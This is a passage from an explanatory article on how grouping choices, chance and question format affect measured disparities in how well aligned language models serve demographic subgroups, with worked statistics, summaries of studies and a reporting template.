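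Language models wrote these conversations from the demographic profiles, so the conversations probably contained little about the respondents' actual values. In a smaller test with 80 real conversations from PRISM, answers also moved away from the group's centre for three of four models, but the test did not measure whether they moved closer to the individual.

### How far subgroups' answers diverge

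Checking every subgroup on every question is a lot of work, and some topics need it more than others. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, proposed a way to find them, using World Values Survey answers from 2,012 people in Singapore. They divided people by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, singly and in pairs, and kept subgroups with at least 30 answers to a question. They then found each subgroup's most common answer and calculated

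$$\text{Modal Diversity Score} = \frac{-\sum_m p(m)\log_2 p(m)}{\log_2 \min(S, C)}$$

where $p(m)$ is the proportion of subgroups whose most common answer is $m$, $S$ is the number of subgroups and $C$ is the number of possible answers. The score is 0 if every subgroup has the same most common answer and 1 if the subgroups are spread as evenly as possible.

One question was how worried people were about a war involving Singapore, and it had four possible answers. The most common answer was "very much" in four of the 12 subgroups defined by sex and age, all women aged 35 or over, and "not much" in the other eight. The numerator is 0.918 and the denominator is $\log_2 4 = 2$, so the score is 0.46.

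The average was 0.187 over all 214 questions, 0.318 for religious values and only 0.084 for social trust and membership of organisations. For 49 questions, the most common answer was the same in every subgroup. An evaluator in Singapore with little time would benefit from starting with religion.

The score can be misleading because it counts only the most common answer in each subgroup. If 51% of one subgroup and 49% of another say yes, the score is 1, although the subgroups hardly differ. If the figures are 90% and 51%, the score is 0, although the gap is much larger. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can silence minorities within subgroups. They also compared the full distribution of answers, and religion was still the most divisive topic.

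A related problem appeared when the researchers trained seven small models to predict each subgroup's most common answer. The relative difference between the best-matched and worst-matched subgroups narrowed from 0.240 to 0.179 when measured by the number of correct answers, but widened from 0.280 to about 0.336 when measured by how far off the answers were. An evaluator who published only the first measure would have reported that training made the models fairer.

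### Reporting distributions and splitting groups

When people within a group differ widely, the simplest remedy is to publish the spread of answers as well as the mean. In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated how offensive a comment was on a five-point scale. Both groups had a mean of 0.375 when the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. But two men chose the second point and two the third, while two women chose the first, one the third and one the fifth.

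The difference shows up in the earth mover's distance, which is how far people's answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other:

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

Here $K$ is the number of points on the scale, and $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the proportions of each group that chose point $k$ or lower. For the men and women, the four differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, so the distance is one point, even though the means are identical. We can't draw conclusions about men and women in general from eight people, but the same calculation works for large groups.

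A single distance can still be small when a model misses a minority's view. Wu and Bodhwani describe a subgroup that splits 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model misplaces only a tenth of the answers, but it leaves out a view that one person in ten holds. They recommend checking separately for missing answers and publishing the uncertainty in the human figures, which are estimates from a sample.

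A distribution shows that some members of a group are badly served, but not who they are. Splitting the group can identify them if the data contain an attribute that separates them from the rest. The evaluator can use the between-group share to decide whether to split. If age accounts for 15% of a wide spread in scores within a religious group, that is a reason to report the group's scores by age band. If no recorded attribute accounts for more than 1%, further splitting will mostly make the samples smaller. Pooling can steady the estimates for small cells, but it can't make up for missing attributes.

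### Grouping people by their answers

A more radical remedy is to ignore demographic labels and group people who answer alike. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* with 348 people who had judged whether English-language tweets were sexist. They measured how often each person called a tweet sexist, how often that person agreed with the majority, and how evenly the person's answers were divided. An algorithm then sorted people with similar scores into three clusters.

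| Cluster | People | Tweets judged sexist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 22% |
| 2 | 224 | 44% |
| 3 | 49 | 64% |

Membership was not significantly associated with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) used another method. Language models wrote a description of each rater's values from examples of that person's judgements, and an algorithm sorted the raters into clusters based on these descriptions. The clusters explained more of the differences between raters than the most predictive demographic groups did.

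The clusters of tweet raters may be less meaningful than they look. Each set of six people judged a different set of about 57 tweets, so some people may have said yes more often because their tweets were worse. Two members of the same cluster could both say yes 44% of the time while objecting to different things. The number of clusters also depended partly on judgement. For the 390 people who rated Spanish tweets, two clusters scored best on the standard criterion, but one of them would have included people who said yes to anywhere from 7% to 89% of tweets, so the researchers chose three.

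Using the same answers to form the groups and to score them also guarantees a gap. Suppose individual alignment scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Splitting people at the median score would produce a gap of 0.16 and a between-group share of 64%. An evaluator should form the groups from one set of questions and score them on another.

Even a sound cluster may not correspond to any group that suffers discrimination. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a pattern can predict people's choices well without matching a stable value, a community or a social group. An employer who rejects Muslim applicants is reacting to their religion, not their survey answers. If Muslims are spread evenly across the clusters, comparing the clusters won't reveal that a hiring model treats them worse. A developer who learns that "cluster 3" is underserved also has no obvious way to find its members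 or ask them what went wrong.

Defenders of clustering can reply that a model serves a person badly if it doesn't reflect her views, whatever her demographic group, and that clusters can reveal groups no official list would name. They can also keep the demographic labels and count how many members of each group fall into the worst-served cluster. Suppose the average score is 0.40 in that cluster and 0.65 outside it, and that the cluster contains 30% of an ethnic minority but 13% of other people. The average is then 0.575 for the minority and about 0.618 for other people. These averages differ by only about 0.04, even though members of the minority are more than twice as likely to be in the worst-served cluster.

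This reply is convincing for tests of whose opinions a model matches, since those tests depend on people's answers, but it does not work for tests of unequal treatment. Those tests have to compare the groups that people discriminate against, no matter how much the members of each group disagree with each other.

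## Testing whether the finding depends on the grouping

Evaluators can usually defend several ways of grouping people. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, showed how much the choice can matter. They trained models to predict which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance, and scored how unevenly each model's errors fell on racial groups, on a scale from 0 (evenly) to 1. Without changing the models, they scored each one in 28 ways. They compared all racial groups with each other or only white people with everyone else, kept or dropped small groups, and tested on seven different sets of people. For 94.5% of the models, the lowest and highest scores were at least 0.9 apart.

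Someone who wanted a discriminatory model to look fair could pick a flattering combination, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking". But the range probably overstates how much honest evaluators would disagree, because the researchers included options they advise against, such as dropping small groups. They also scored the largest difference between any two groups, and the smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a few people could raise the score to nearly 1.

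### A procedure for checking

Simson and colleagues' method, multiverse analysis, repeats an analysis under every reasonable set of choices. It takes little extra work in a disparity evaluation, because changing the groups requires no new answers from people or models.

1. **Fix the main scheme before calculating any scores.** The evaluator writes down the purpose, the attributes and categories, the weights, and the rules for people who tick several boxes or none.

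2. **List the defensible alternatives.** An alternative belongs on the list if a competent colleague with the same purpose might have chosen it. *IPMAN* (2026) cites a criticism of one multiverse analysis with 3.6 billion versions, many of them poorly justified, which made the result look more uncertain than it was.

3. **Rerun the comparison under each alternative.** It is easiest to change one choice at a time and then try combinations. If there are too many combinations, a random sample will do. Simson and colleagues could identify the most important of their modelling choices from 1% of 61,440 combinations.

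4. **Compare the results.** The evaluator checks whether the same group is worst served, whether the gap is about the same size, and whether the models stay in the same order.

5. **Explain each disagreement.** It may come from a mistake, from chance, or from two schemes that answer different questions.

Suppose an evaluator has scored 3,000 people's alignment with two models, X and Y. The main scheme divides these people into five religious groups of 600, and the other schemes also use equal-sized groups.

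| Scheme | Groups | Worst-served group | Gap, model X | Gap, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion (main) | 5 | Orthodox Christians | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Religion and gender | 10 | Orthodox men | 0.058 | 0.047 |
| Country | 20 | Greece | 0.070 | 0.085 |
| Age | 5 | Over 65 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

The finding about Orthodox Christians depends little on the grouping. Adding gender barely changes it, and the worst-served country is mostly Orthodox. But the ranking of the models changes with the grouping, because Y has the smaller gap between religions and X has the smaller gap between countries.

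### Mistakes and different questions

Simple arithmetic can reveal many mistakes. The population mean must be the same under every scheme that gives each person exactly one label. If the mean is 0.63 by religion and 0.64 by country, one calculation has probably left people out, most likely those who did not state their religion. If splitting groups into smaller ones narrows the gap, the evaluator has left people out or made another error. Comparing population means does not work as a check when groups overlap.

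Other disagreements arise because the results answer different questions, and both answers are correct. Model Y is better for a developer who wants to treat religions alike, and model X is better for one who wants to treat countries alike. Likewise, in the earlier example of 800 people, country B was worse served on average, but the worst-served people lived in country A.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes a similar case, in which AI agents analysed in many ways one international survey on immigration and welfare. Pooling all the countries made a positive conclusion more likely, while removing stable differences between countries made a negative one more likely. Both results could be right, because pooling includes comparisons between countries, whereas the other method looks only at changes over time within each country.

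A majority vote among schemes would not settle such a disagreement, because the evaluator chose the schemes and some may be near-copies of each other. If eight out of ten agree, that does not make the conclusion 80% likely to be true.

Evaluators should also check the order of models separately. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tested language models for bias and found that 9 of 28 pairs of models switched order between tasks. To compare two models' gaps, an evaluator can repeatedly resample the respondents and recalculate both gaps each time. Both gaps are calculated from the same respondents, so they share much of the sampling error, and the difference between them is often more precise than their separate margins of error suggest.

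### Gaps that arise by chance

Even if a model serves every group equally well, the group means will differ a little because each comes from a sample. Chance therefore pushes the gap above zero, and it pushes harder when there are more groups. For $k$ equally served groups of $n$ people, the expected gap is

$$E(\text{gap}) = d_k \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of individual scores and $d_k$ is the average distance between the highest and lowest of $k$ random draws from a standard bell curve. The value of $d_k$ is 2.33 for 5 groups, 3.73 for 20 and 4.50 for 50. With a standard deviation of 0.10 and 50 people per group, $s/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.0141, which gives the first column of gaps below.

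| Number of groups | Expected gap, 50 people per group | Expected gap, 1,000 people in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 50 | 0.064 | 0.101 |

The last column is closer to what happens in practice, because splitting a fixed sample into more groups also makes each one smaller. Even if the groups did not really differ, dividing 1,000 people into 50 groups would produce an average gap of about 0.10, larger than the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria in the European survey.

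Other common measures have the same problem. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) tested six ways of summarising differences between groups and found that all of them exaggerated the differences. In their simulations with 5,000 people, the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. Someone testing a model across 40 languages and 15 age bands could therefore conclude that it had larger disparities by language than by age, even if it treated everyone equally.

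When groups differ in size, the smallest tend to appear at both ends of the ranking because their means vary most. An evaluator should be suspicious if the best-served and worst-served groups are both tiny.

### Separating real gaps from noise

The most direct remedy is to estimate how large a gap would appear by chance if the groups did not differ. The evaluator shuffles the group labels among the respondents, keeping everyone's score and every group's size the same, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. With 20 groups of 50, chance would produce a gap above 0.071 about 5% of the time, so an observed gap of 0.06 would be unremarkable. In the example with models X and Y, five groups of 600 would have an average gap of 0.009 by chance, so the age gaps of 0.012 and 0.010 are no evidence of a disparity.

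To test whether religion matters within countries, the evaluator can shuffle religious labels only among people who live in the same country.

Another remedy is to estimate how much the groups' true means vary, by subtracting the part that comes from sampling:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_g (A_g - \bar{A})^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_g \frac{s_g^2}{n_g}$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, $\bar{A}$ is the plain average of their means, and $s_g$ and $n_g$ are the standard deviation and size of group $g$. Suppose the means of 20 groups of 50 have a variance of 0.0005. Sampling accounts for 0.10²/50 = 0.0002 of this, leaving 0.0003, so the true means have a standard deviation of about 0.017. If the result is negative, the evaluator reports zero. This estimate is easier than the gap to compare between schemes with different numbers of groups, but it does not identify the worst-served group. (Structured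 regression, described earlier, reduces the noise in each group's own estimate.)

Any such estimate needs a margin of error, but the usual way of calculating one, the bootstrap, can fail badly. It involves drawing many new samples from the respondents and measuring how much the result varies. The original group means already contain sampling error, and each new sample adds more. In Lum and colleagues' simulations with 100 equally served groups, the 95% intervals from the ordinary bootstrap never contained the true variance of zero in 1,000 trials. When the researchers subtracted both sources of error, the intervals contained it more than 99% of the time.

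The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals suggested that its success in identifying high earners differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals for both included zero.

An evaluator usually also wants to know which groups are underserved. Testing 20 equally served groups separately at the 5% significance threshold gives about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction limits this chance to 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With 50 people per group, a group must score about 0.043 below the population mean to count as underserved with the correction, compared with 0.028 without it.

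The correction makes real disparities easier to miss. If a group's true score is 0.04 below the population mean, the uncorrected test would detect it about 81% of the time and the corrected test about 42%. That is a good reason to name a few important comparisons in advance, correct only for those, and treat the rest as hypotheses to test later.

The best way to check a group's low score is with new data. Even if all 20 groups were equal, the lowest would score about 0.026 below the population mean on average, and would probably score closer to the mean in a fresh sample. An evaluator could choose the group using half of the respondents and measure its score on the other half, but that leaves only 25 people per group. Recruiting 200 more members of the suspect group would be better, and would give a margin of error of about 0.014.

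### Averaging over comparisons or groups

Developers often want one number for how well a model serves everyone, and that number depends on whether they weight people or groups equally. Suppose 900 university graduates have a mean score of 0.70, 80 people who finished only secondary school have 0.60, and 20 who finished only primary school have 0.50. The overall mean is 0.688 if every person counts equally, close to the graduates' score, but 0.60 if every group does.

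The second average shows poor service to small groups more clearly, but it depends on how the evaluator divides people. Splitting the graduates into bachelor's, master's and doctoral groups that each score 0.70 raises this average from 0.60 to 0.64. Merging the two smaller groups instead also raises it to 0.64. In both cases, everyone's score is unchanged and the average over people is still 0.688.

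In preference datasets, one person may make many comparisons between answers. Counting every comparison equally gives more weight to people who made more of them, and to larger groups.

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of average for education groups. They trained a small Llama model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. They then measured how much more probable the model made people's preferred answers than their rejected ones. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, the education groups with the fewest comparisons tended to score below both averages, while some other groups scored well above the average over comparisons.

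This result is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers tested on only 425 comparisons from each dataset. A group that supplied 2% of those would have had eight or nine comparisons.

MixDPO is a version of DPO that allows for some preferences being stronger than others. With another small model on PRISM, it raised both averages compared with ordinary DPO. This doesn't show that it narrowed the gap, because both averages would also rise if the best-served groups gained most. On an Anthropic dataset that records no demographics, one version of MixDPO did worse overall than ordinary DPO, beating a baseline model in 58% of comparisons compared with 69% for ordinary DPO.

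### One alignment process under three groupings

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) measured the effects of alignment by English dialect, language and country. They tested nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, before and after training on example answers and on preferences. The study is a useful early example of how a finding can change with the grouping, though the models are old and small by current standards.

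| Grouping | Test | Change after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| US, Indian and Nigerian English | Guessing a secret word from the transcript of a game | Accuracy rose, but the gap grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 |
| Nine languages | Reading comprehension and question answering | Most languages improved, but question answering in Bengali got worse |
| Seven countries | Matching survey answers | Models moved towards US opinions relative to those of Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not Germany, Australia or Brazil |

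The growth of the dialect gap is less damning than it looks. Before alignment, the Mistral model guessed only about 8% of the words correctly in any dialect, so there was little room for a gap. In one version, training on example answers then raised accuracy for all three groups, by 29.3 points for US speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers.

The language results show that merging groups can hide a loss in one of them. One model improved in most languages other than English but got worse in Bengali. Its developers had meant to train it in English, but about 13% of its training examples turned out to be in other languages, which probably explains the improvements. Only 71 examples were in Bengali. An evaluator who put all languages other than English into one group could have reported an improvement and missed the loss in Bengali.

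The three results don't isolate the effect of grouping, because Ryan and colleagues also changed the task. They measured accuracy for dialects and languages but agreement with opinions for countries. A cleaner test would use the same people and the same task, and change only the grouping.

Later work has followed up parts of the study without repeating it exactly. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote the same requests in different varieties of English and measured whether models' replies took on features of the user's variety. Alignment made replies more standard for nearly all users. OLMo-2-7B, for example, matched British spelling much less after alignment, but it had hardly matched African American English even before alignment, so the difference between the two groups, as measured by the replies, shrank.

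The finding did not depend on the grouping when judged by what the training rewarded. Kou and colleagues also measured how preference training changed the probability of replies that matched the user's variety of English. After they adjusted for how likely each reply already was, the training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten series of models. However, they devised this comparison after registering their analysis plan. Their planned analysis found a difference in the same direction in nine of the ten series, but it was statistically clear in only two.

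Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven models, before and after alignment, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. After alignment, six of the seven shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 shifted most, from roughly neutral to strongly favouring China. Six out of seven could easily happen by chance, and favouring a country in a dispute is different from sharing its people's opinions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that alignment moves every model towards the United States.

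The finding can also depend on the reference population. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared versions of OLMo-2-7B with answers from three surveys. Alignment brought the model closer to people's answers in the World Values Survey but, without a further correction, moved it further from those in the other two. An evaluator who used only one survey could have reported that alignment helped or that it did harm, depending on which survey they chose.

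### Changing the format of the questions

A finding that holds under every reasonable grouping may still depend on how the evaluator asked the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models of the time 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options, or had the models reply with the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

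A shift that large can change which country a model seems to match. Suppose everyone in one country answers 0.40 and everyone in another answers 0.60. A model that answers 0.45 is closer to the first country, but if a new format moves its answer to 0.564, it becomes closer to the second. If the model had answered 0.80 and moved to 0.914, both countries' scores would have fallen equally and the gap between them would have stayed at 0.20. Format therefore matters most when a model's answer lies between the groups. Khan and colleagues measured shifts in the models' answers, not in the gaps between countries, and some shifts may cancel out over many questions.

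They also reexamined a finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. The model favoured some of the 11 countries over others when it had four answer options and no neutral one, but it chose "no preference" every time when a neutral option was available. This makes the original claim of a deep bias much weaker, but it doesn't prove that the model is impartial, since a model could choose the neutral answer and still treat people unequally when a task requires it to choose between them.

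An evaluator should repeat the main comparison with the options reversed and with and without a neutral answer, and report the gap for each format. Asking a question 20 times in one format, as Wightman and colleagues did, measures random variation but not the effect of the format. Both measurements are useful because some of the apparent effect of a new format is random variation. In *BiAxisBias*, results were unstable 10.5% of the time across three wordings and 6.3% of the time when the wording was identical.

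Khan and colleagues recommend registering an evaluation plan in advance, because anyone who can try many formats can find one that supports a preferred conclusion. Anyone who can try many grouping schemes can do the same.

### A reporting template

A reader can judge these choices only if the evaluator reports them. Here is a template, filled in for the evaluation of models X and Y.

| Item | Example |
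|---|---|
| Purpose | Find religious groups whose opinions the models match worse than other people's |
| Categories | Catholic, Protestant, Orthodox, Muslim, no religion |
| Assignment rule | Respondents chose one answer from a list |
| Group sizes | 600 in each group |
| Exclusions | 45 people who left the question blank, with a mean score of 0.61 compared with 0.63 for those included; 30 members of other religions, too few to score separately |
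| Merges | Lutheran, Reformed and Anglican respondents combined as Protestant before scoring |
| Weights | Survey weights within each country, with no adjustment for the size of its population |
| Alternative schemes tried | Religion and gender: Orthodox men worst served, same order of models. Country: Greece worst served, order of models reversed. Age: gap no larger than chance would produce |
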